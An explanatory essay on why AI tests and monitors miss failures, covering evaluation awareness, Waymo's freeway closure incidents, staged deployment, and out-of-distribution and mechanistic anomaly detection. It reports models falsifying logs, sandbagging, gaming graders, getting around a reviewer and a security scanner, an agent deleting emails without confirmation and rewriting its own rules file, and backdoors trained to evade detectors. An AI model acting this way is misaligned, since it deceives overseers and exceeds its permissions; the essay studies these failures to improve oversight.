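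Later training improved the model's behaviour on one test and worsened it on another. When the model was under pressure to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. When a high score would count against the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of cases. On the first test, the model may have learned to be honest about logs, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which, and the two would lead to different behaviour in a job where nobody checks the logs.

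None of this proves that a language model has the wrong goal in the way the CoinRun agent did. Tests of newer models also show that restraint can carry over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, through three tests of whether they respect limits. It built the first two after Astra's training ended and didn't train Astra on situations designed to resemble the third.

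| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

Astra did better on all three tests, which is evidence that its training taught more than a list of cases. But its failure rates still ranged from 0% to 19%, even though the tests are closely related. The result of the first or third test alone would have given no reason to expect 19% on the second. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere.

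### Models that recognise a test

A test also gives misleading results if the system behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Calvo and Wellisz showed a similar problem with employees, who can relax whenever they know that their supervisor isn't watching.

In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months later, and according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had shown. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests without mentioning it, and concludes that future versions will always recognise them silently unless OpenAI changes course. The International AI Safety Report 2026,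 written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, similarly finds that models in general distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

How much this matters depends on how often a model recognises a test and what it does then. As a pessimistic assumption, suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises one. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test cases, and none of the cases in real use look like tests, then

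$$\text{rate in use}=\frac{\text{rate in the test}}{1-r}.$$

For Astra's test rate of 0.063% and $r=9.6\%$, the rate in use would be 0.07%, which is hardly higher. But a model may recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. If Astra silently recognised 90% of the tasks, its rate in use would be 0.63%. Astra's rate in use would equal Sol's if Astra recognised about 55% of the tasks and Sol recognised only the 2.8% it wrote about. If a model recognises every test, its test rate is zero whatever it does in use.

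OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Openly expressed awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but silent awareness still could. A model can also become careless when it mistakes real work for a test, for example by deleting a real database that it treats as fake.

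*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that the test with the planted target is contrived and easy to recognise, and notes that Astra reasoned about its grading in about half of the runs. That is a good reason to give less weight to Astra's zero attacks on the target. However, any hacking exercise is easy to recognise as an exercise, and a model that recognises one may still not know that a particular server is a trap. Sol attacked the trap in most of its runs on the same exercises, so the models do differ, though perhaps only in how they behave when they know they will be graded.

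Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model not to think about tests may only teach it to hide such reasoning. Replaying real conversations avoids part of the problem because they look less like tests. In OpenAI's work with the GPT-5 series, models mistook replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as they did real ones. The figures for Astra suggest that this is harder to achieve with agents, although the comparison is imperfect because the original conversations came from a mixture of models.

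### Waymo and the closed freeway

Makers of self-driving cars state in advance the conditions they designed the automated driving system for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are called the *operational design domain*. Outside them, the car should stop safely or leave the driving to a person.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has one of the best safety records in the field. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 5 November, three of these cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were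 holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The record is consistent with the failures because the 82% counts injury crashes, so a car that drives into a closure and hits nobody doesn't affect it. Most of the miles were probably not on freeways, since Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides for about two months after similar incidents. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

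An average can also hide a rare condition even when that condition causes crashes. Suppose that people crash equally often on every mile, and that the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than people on 999 miles out of 1,000 but ten times as many on the remaining mile. The overall rate, relative to human drivers, would be

$$0.999\times 0.18+0.001\times 10\approx 0.19,$$

or 81% fewer injury crashes. Nobody would notice the dangerous mile in that figure.

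Performance varies between ordinary conditions too. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Relative to human drivers, the cars therefore crashed 2.7 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so anyone who used the Phoenix figure to predict results in San Francisco would have greatly overestimated the cars' safety advantage there.

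Most of this evidence concerns the lower link, because the AI failed to steer its car correctly. The upper link largely worked, since the regulator could bar the cars and Waymo could take them off the freeways. The incident with the patrol cars is closer to a failure of the upper link, because the officers were telling everyone behind them to hold back.

After the incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. The regulator said that cars kept entering construction zones despite those changes. To check such a correction, Waymo has to count the closures its cars encounter rather than the miles they drive. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 closures without a mistake to show that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Testing on simulated closures would be quicker, but it would only work if the simulations reproduced whatever made the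 cars fail at real ones.

"Freeway" was too broad a category for an operational design domain if a closure can appear on a freeway overnight. A delivery company that limits its AI to one country has the same problem, because a strike or a new customs rule can change conditions there. No one can list every relevant condition, so the system would also need a way to detect unlisted ones.

### When the system itself changes

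Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by earlier versions. The version of a system is therefore part of its tested range. This matters even more for AI agents that accumulate notes, because they can change without anyone installing an update.

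Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two cases with OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In the first, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a mailbox. When the conversation grew too long for the agent's working memory, software shortened it and dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the second, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file describing how the agent should behave, and its owner noticed only two weeks later.

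A short trial could have missed both problems, because the first appears only once the memory fills up and the second builds up over several nights. Sheth and colleagues conclude that people have to keep checking a system's safety as it changes, because an agent that was acceptably safe when certified can later exceed the same risk threshold. They are mainly concerned with AI that endlessly generates new behaviour, but they expect weaker versions of the problem in any agent with a lasting memory. The logistics AI would have such a memory, so a thousand one-hour trials would be poor evidence of how it behaves over a thousand hours without a break.

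### Widening scope in stages

Since no test covers everything, developers can widen an AI's scope in stages and use each stage to learn about the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, internal use, and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Monitoring automatically stops a job if the model gets online, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. GPT-6 Astra then had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

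| Stage | What it can show | What is new at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research, offline | Whether the model cheats on its tasks or tries to break out | Real accounts, real colleagues and jobs that last for days |
| Use within the company | How the model behaves in real work while specialists watch | Many more users, some of them hostile, and unfamiliar kinds of work |
| Public release | How often the model fails in everyday use | Jobs that people hand over only after the model has earned their trust |

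Using a model within the company first can reveal failures while their consequences are still fairly small. OpenAI describes a long-running model that got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The model said openly that it was trying to get around the scanner. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused the model's internal use, turned the incidents into new tests, and built monitoring that looks at the whole sequence of actions. Internal use showed that the existing safeguards were of the wrong kind, because checking each action separately would have missed the problem.

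If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes tests based on misbehaviour they caught, they may also select for misbehaviour they don't catch. This danger, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention, is a reason to keep some tests out of training.

When a stage adds only more of the same work, the rule of three shows how far the previous stage reaches. After $N$ clean runs, the expected number of failures in the next $M$ runs is, with 95% confidence, at most about

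$$\frac{3M}{N}.$$

If the logistics AI has signed 3,000 small contracts without a bad one, the next 1,000 should bring at most one bad contract on average, and the next 30,000 at most 30. The company can decide whether it could accept that many, or first let the AI reach 4,000 contracts and then recalculate.

The formula gives no limit if the new contracts are in another country, are a hundred times larger, or can't be cancelled. Changing only one of these at a time makes it easier for the company to tell why something went wrong. But some changes can't be made in small steps, such as letting an AI sign without approval. Some behaviour can also appear only in teams above a certain size, as happened with the groups that settled on a word their members disliked.

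For such a step, the company needs an argument about why the old evidence still applies. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

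A safety case for sending the logistics AI into a new country would have to address the differences one by one. The company could test the AI on that country's customs rules before it starts. It could limit the damage from early mistakes by allowing only contracts that it can cancel within a week. It could also have the AI plan deliveries there for three months while human planners make the real decisions, and then compare the two sets of plans. This would show whether the AI understands the roads and the rules, but not how local carriers respond once they learn to predict its offers, because the AI makes no offers during those three months.

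## Can a system be made to notice that it has left the tested range?

Once the AI makes real offers in the new country, it will meet situations that the safety case doesn't cover. The company would like an alarm that goes off when this happens. Research on such alarms is called *out-of-distribution detection*, which means telling whether an input comes from a different distribution than the examples used to train or test a system. An alarm that goes to people supports the upper link, while one that the AI uses to notice changes in its agents or their surroundings supports the lower link.

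A typical detector gives each case a strangeness score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases fall below it, so the other 5% cause false alarms. The share of unfamiliar cases the detector catches depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated an input as strange if the highest of these probabilities was low. The paper measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar case looks stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. A network that sorted photos into ten kinds of object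 reached 95% when the unfamiliar images were photos of scenes. A program that labelled parts of speech in newspaper articles reached only 61% on weblogs, which read much like newspapers. The probabilities themselves were misleading. A network trained on handwritten digits was on average 91% confident about random noise, and the method worked there only because the network was usually even more confident about real digits.

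Another score measures distance from known examples. Before a neural network answers, it turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its internal representation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged these lists over the training examples of each class $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$. They also computed a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number normally varies and which numbers vary together. The strangeness of $x$ is then

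$$\min_c\;(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest centre. In words, it is the squared distance from the closest group of known examples, measured in units of that group's normal variation.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, a parcel's weight and size, with a correlation of 0.9 because big parcels tend to be heavy. A parcel that is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 4.2. One that is two standard deviations heavier than average but two standard deviations smaller has a squared distance of 80, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is remarkable on its own.

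Lee and colleagues tested this on a network trained on everyday objects, using photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the network's confidence flagged 32% of the house numbers as unfamiliar, and the plain distance flagged 55%. The distance flagged 96% when the researchers combined several layers of the network and slightly altered each image before scoring it.

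In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither score measures whether an input is new. Low confidence means that no single answer clearly scores best, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous inputs. A large distance means that the representation is unusual, but a network learns to represent only what helps with its task, so a new input can have an ordinary representation. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It represented dogs much like cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance. With larger networks, even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't always separate their representations, so no score based on those representations could have fully separated them either. Similarly, an AI that has learned to sort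 crates by weight and destination may represent a crate of live bees exactly like a crate of honey with the same weight and destination.

A company can also train several models on the same data and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) showed letters to networks trained on digits. The networks disagreed more about letters that look unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. On larger image collections, Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that disagreement was sometimes a 30–40% worse signal than the uncertainty of a single model. They suggest that groups of models help mainly because averaging several detectors works better than using one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026),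 which covers networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement involves no comparison with the training data. Models that have converged on similar solutions will agree even when they are wrong, so comparing several copies of one logistics AI would reveal very little.

### A guaranteed rate of false alarms

*Conformal prediction* turns any of these scores into a test with a known rate of false alarms. Suppose the company has scores for 19 known shipments when a new one arrives. If the 20 shipments are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order, each is equally likely to be the strangest, so the new one has a 1 in 20 chance. An alarm that goes off only when a new shipment is stranger than all 19 known ones therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

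In general, if $k$ of $n$ known cases are at least as strange as the new one, the detector computes

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

and raises an alarm if $p$ is at most $\alpha$. The false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$. With 999 known shipments and $\alpha=1\%$, the alarm goes off when no more than nine of them are as strange as the new one.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the strangeness score were a random number, the false-alarm rate would still be 5%, but the detector would also catch only 5% of the unfamiliar shipments. As *Robust Validation* (2020) notes, the method doesn't guarantee the same rate for every kind of case. An overall rate of 5% could mean no false alarms for nine-tenths of shipments and a 50% rate for the tenth that carry vaccines. The rate is also an average over the sets of known cases that the company might have collected. With only 19 known cases, the company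 has a one in ten chance of setting a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 11%.

Expanding a system's scope breaks exchangeability. If all the known shipments are domestic and the foreign ones come later, the order isn't random. The company wants some of the extra alarms this causes, but it can no longer tell how many to expect from harmless shipments. The problem is clearer when the company uses the same ranking to promise delivery times. If its forecasts were off by at most 40 minutes in 19 deliveries, a window of 40 minutes either side of the next forecast has a 95% chance of containing the actual delivery time. That chance drops to zero if customs officers in the new country hold every truck for ten hours.

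*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes methods that repair the guarantee for particular kinds of shift. If foreign shipments rise from 10% to 50% of the total but are otherwise the same as before, the company can give each known foreign shipment a weight of 5 and each domestic one a weight of 0.56. Weighting can't help with a country for which the company has no known shipments. Other methods guarantee a result for the worst shift within a stated limit, but the company has to know the limit.

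*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) dropped the assumption of exchangeability and kept adjusting the method to its recent results. Over long periods, this method provably reaches the target rate however the data changes. In a simplified version, a delivery company widens its predicted window by 19 minutes after each miss and narrows it by one minute after each delivery that arrives within it. As long as the width neither grows nor shrinks forever, the widening and narrowing must balance over time, which takes 19 hits for every miss, or a 5% miss rate.

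The adaptive guarantee does not cover any particular delivery. With the ten-hour customs delay, this rule would miss 30 times in a row before the window was wide enough. It also requires feedback on whether each prediction was right. For parcels, the company gets that feedback within a day and can tolerate 30 late deliveries, but 30 bad contracts might be too many.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested such guarantees on small language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message. The model abstains when its risk score is too high, and it should get at most 10% of the messages it answers wrong. In 27 tests under changed conditions, a standard conformal method missed this target 9 to 14 times. With certified thresholds, a confidence score missed it 5 to 15 times, and a score learned from several warning signs missed it 3 to 5 times.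 To certify a threshold, the researchers tried thresholds on held-out cases from strict to lenient and stopped when they could no longer be 90% sure of meeting the target. The learned score may have done better partly because they fitted it in part on two other shifts in conditions. They write that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has never encountered.

### Why no detector works everywhere

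In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved a more general limit on learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They count detection as learnable if, with enough examples, the method's error approaches the lowest that its class of models could achieve, whatever mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs it is then tested on.

A system can't be made to notice that it has left the tested range if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, suppose a detector has only the paperwork for each shipment, and half of the familiar shipments and half of the unfamiliar ones carry identical paperwork marked "mixed goods". If 1% of new shipments are unfamiliar, the detector should let mixed goods pass, and it will misclassify about 0.5% of all shipments. If 99% are unfamiliar, it should flag mixed goods, with the same error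 rate. But the training data contains only familiar shipments and is the same in both cases, so the detector must treat mixed goods the same way in both. If it lets them pass when 99% of shipments are unfamiliar, it will misclassify about 49.5% of all shipments.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for classes of models that meet three conditions: the class has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), it can classify infinitely many inputs as familiar, and for every input it includes at least one model that would flag that input as unfamiliar. Roughly, a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar inputs may lie in gaps that the chosen model classifies as familiar. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

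A computer has a finite number of possible inputs, so that condition technically holds. This helps little in practice, because the proof allows the number of examples needed to be enormous. The fleet of 300 agents alone has at least $2^{300}$ possible states.

Detectors with a narrower purpose are still possible under the theorem. For example, detection is learnable if the familiar data can follow only a limited number of distributions and a single model does nearly as well as possible on them and on everything unfamiliar that might come with them. In practice, this condition is more likely to hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, so choosing a better threshold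 doesn't avoid them. A company has to decide which changes it fears most and test a detector on each of them.

### Did the output arise for the usual reason?

An AI can process a familiar input in an unfamiliar way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for this inside the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on alignment, introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show. It usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If it foresees that a robber will swap the diamond for a perfect fake, it predicts the same picture for a different reason.

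The proposal is to explain why the model predicts a diamond in a set of trusted cases, then check whether that explanation also covers each new case. The main application is to the upper link, where an AI might answer honestly during training only because it expects lies to be caught, and later lie when it sees an opportunity. The researchers hope that its answers in the two situations come from different internal mechanisms, even if the inputs look alike.

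*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a small example. A circuit takes three numbers and accepts them if the larger of the first two equals the larger of the last two. It accepts 7, 9, 4 because the middle number is the largest, and it accepts 8, 3, 8 because the outer numbers match. If the numbers are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, the second reason accounts for only 1.4% of acceptances. Only the way the circuit reached its answer distinguishes the rare case, since the output is the same and the numbers in 8, 3, 8 are ordinary.

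Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "reason" for a large network, as the proposal itself states. The Alignment Research Center still describes its work as theoretical research on formal explanations of how networks behave. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), available tools can identify which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are active.

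In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested statistical detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names and then had to pick out the faulty mode on hard questions. Among detectors that could also use unlabelled test data, the best had an average AUROC of 94% on Mistral 7B but 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the averages for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. Results had looked stronger in EleutherAI's earlier experiments, which used only two names, probably because detectors could pick up on the name. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works for all models and tasks.

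Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with a different signal. They make many small changes to a model's weights and record how well each altered version reproduces the original answer. If the model handles two inputs with the same mechanism, the same changes should disturb both. So an input is suspect if its results don't rise and fall with those of any trusted examples. They tested this on language models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a certain trigger sets off. The table gives the AUROC on Gemma 2 2B.

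| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four detectors based on internal representations | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| The user turns out to be a software engineer | 55% | 76% | 98% |
| A backdoor trained to look normal inside the model | 66% | 91% | 100% |

The results were weaker for image models whose backdoor came from very few training examples. On a scale where 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.93 when 5% of the training images carried the trigger and 0.63 when 0.1% did. The best rival method scored 0.83 and 0.59 respectively. Those scores assume the most favourable threshold, which a company wouldn't know in advance. The method needs examples in which people trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and it takes much more computation than a distance score. Keenan and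 colleagues therefore suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation. Researchers had planted all these anomalies, and nobody knows whether a deceptive mechanism that arose by itself would stand out as clearly.

### When a whole course of action is unfamiliar

An agent's mistake can change what it encounters next, whereas an image classifier's error on one photo doesn't affect the next photo. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes such shifts as cascading: a request may be new, a tool may work differently, its replies may take an unknown form, or all of these may change together. If a carrier's booking system starts returning prices in another currency, the logistics AI may choose the wrong carrier, then the wrong warehouse, and each later step will look reasonable given the one before.

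In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when an assumption behind a working solution no longer holds. They took command-line tasks that an agent could solve and broke an assumption behind the solution, for example by making a folder read-only when the agent would expect to write to it. The tasks remained solvable, but on one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

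| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Noticing a change was often easier than responding to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed that something was different in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 then identified what had changed in 78.5% of runs and revised its plan in 77.5%, while the corresponding figures for Grok-4.20 were 55.3% and 47.1%. When the instructions described the change exactly, the models recovered on average 72% of the success they had lost. An agent alerted only that something is unfamiliar would presumably recover less.

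A small model solved 11.1% of the changed tasks when trained on ordinary tasks and 29.5% when half of its training tasks had changed environments. The mixed training did not worsen its performance on the original tasks.

Recognising a change when it arrives can also be too late. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a simulated company whose business conditions worsen after about 40 of 132 months. By then, a human player had built up more than $150 million in cash, while most AI agents still had about the $15 million they started with. Most of the agents' failures came between months 40 and 60.

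Other researchers monitor an agent's sequence of actions from outside, which helps the upper link if people receive the alarm. General-purpose models do this poorly. In *TrajAD* (2026), the small model Phi-3 detected only 28% of faulty sequences, and untrained monitors identified both the fault and its location less than 10% of the time. They tended to miss odd steps if the agent reached its goal. For *Trajectory Guard* (2026), Advani trained a small network to check whether a plan fits its task and whether its steps follow a sensible order. It caught 86–92% of real failures in two outside collections and took 32 milliseconds per plan, 17 to 27 times faster than using a language model as judge. Advani points out that averaging over all the steps would dilute a single strange one. But if each step were tested separately with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 63% of faultless 100-step plans would set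 off at least one alarm.

### Ten real cases in a million

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose the logistics AI and its agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are truly outside the tested range. A detector that catches 90% of such actions and has a 1% false-alarm rate raises nine real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 104 people working eight hours a day. These reviewers would see a real case so rarely that they would probably stop expecting one.

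AUROC hides this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar cases are, a weakness Hendrycks and Gimpel noted in 2016. Test sets in which half the cases are faulty hide it too. If a monitor catches 90% of the faults in such a set and 90% of its alarms are correct, its false-alarm rate is 10%. At a million actions a day, that would mean about 100,000 false alarms.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about nine false alarms per million actions. To guarantee a rate that low, a conformal test needs at least 111,000 known cases, all exchangeable with the new ones.

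Using several detectors in a row would remove most false alarms if the detectors made independent mistakes. If a second detector with the same error rates checked every alarm, about eight real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. A third would leave about seven real alarms and one false one. But Johnston and colleagues found that tasks on which one detector did well were usually easy for the others too, and the results of two of their detectors had a correlation of 0.97. A second detector helps most if it uses a different kind of signal, as Keenan and colleagues propose.

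The company can detect a change more easily by counting alarms than by investigating each one. If actions set off false alarms independently, the daily total of about 10,000 will normally vary by only 100 or so. A total of 10,500 would be strong evidence of a change, and just 560 additional out-of-range actions would produce it. Saeed and colleagues used a similar method, comparing the mix of answers in a model's last 50 decisions with its usual mix. They detected 95–99% of the shifts in which only the frequency of the right answers had changed, while detectors based on confidence or internal representations missed those shifts. Counting works well when a company enters a new country, because thousands of actions change at once, but it can't find ten isolated cases.

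### Unfamiliar or harmful?

An alarm can correctly detect an unfamiliar case when nothing is wrong. The company's first parcel to Iceland, for example, is unfamiliar but most likely harmless. Harm can also look completely normal, as when the driver scans parcels and keeps them. Saeed and colleagues left distance from known examples out of their risk score because it predicted errors in some tests but not in others. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and some that closely resembled known ones got confident wrong answers.

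Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty of telling harmful behaviour from unusual behaviour. An unusual mechanism may be a clever solution to a rare problem, and harmful behaviour already present in the trusted examples will count as normal. In an interview by Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center discusses how to relate strange mechanisms to bad behaviour as one of the approach's core problems.

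An alarm should therefore change what the AI may do next, but it shouldn't be treated as proof that the AI has done anything wrong. How drastic the change should be depends on what it costs. If one alarm in 1,100 is real and a real case costs $500,000, ignoring an alarm costs about $450 on average. Holding a booking for an hour may cost $20, so the company should hold it even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Stopping a truck full of vaccines in the heat could cost $50,000, so the truck should keep going while someone investigates.

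Stopping works best for actions that can wait. It is dangerous when the AI is in the middle of driving on a freeway or holding back water at a dam. The Alignment Research Center proposes shutting down a system that shows signs of turning against people and retraining it on the case in question. It says people would need another safeguard in some high-stakes situations, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or nobody might be able to judge the case.

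The AI can also ask a person to take over when its confidence is low. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a way to limit what an agent does, which is different from making the agent able to handle the situation. Asking also takes up reviewers' limited attention, and at a flooded crossroads the answer may not come in time.

A safe mode avoids the wait. After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues' system switches to the stricter of two certified thresholds, so an alarm can only make it answer less often. The company's trucks could drive to the nearest depot with a cold store, and its AI could renew existing contracts but sign no new ones. People should choose these responses beforehand, because an AI outside its tested range may be a poor judge of what is safe. They also need to test the safe mode under the conditions it will run in. A depot can easily take one diverted truck, but if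 a storm sets off the alarm in all 300 at once, it will be full before most of them arrive.

The AI then needs a way to return to normal work. When Saeed and colleagues' system receives correct answers for the new conditions, it trains an updated model. It adopts the update only if the model does significantly better on held-out new cases and loses no more than five percentage points on older ones. This method was more accurate than five other ways of updating a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but with a 4-billion-parameter model it was 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than the others because it adopted updates cautiously. The system also sets a separate certified threshold for the new conditions, which extends the tested range.

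The company should train the AI to handle flagged shipments correctly, but the reward should not depend on whether the alarm goes off. An AI that learns to avoid alarms may learn to evade the detector. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, the backdoor that was built to look normal came from training that penalised the model whenever its internal activity revealed the trigger.
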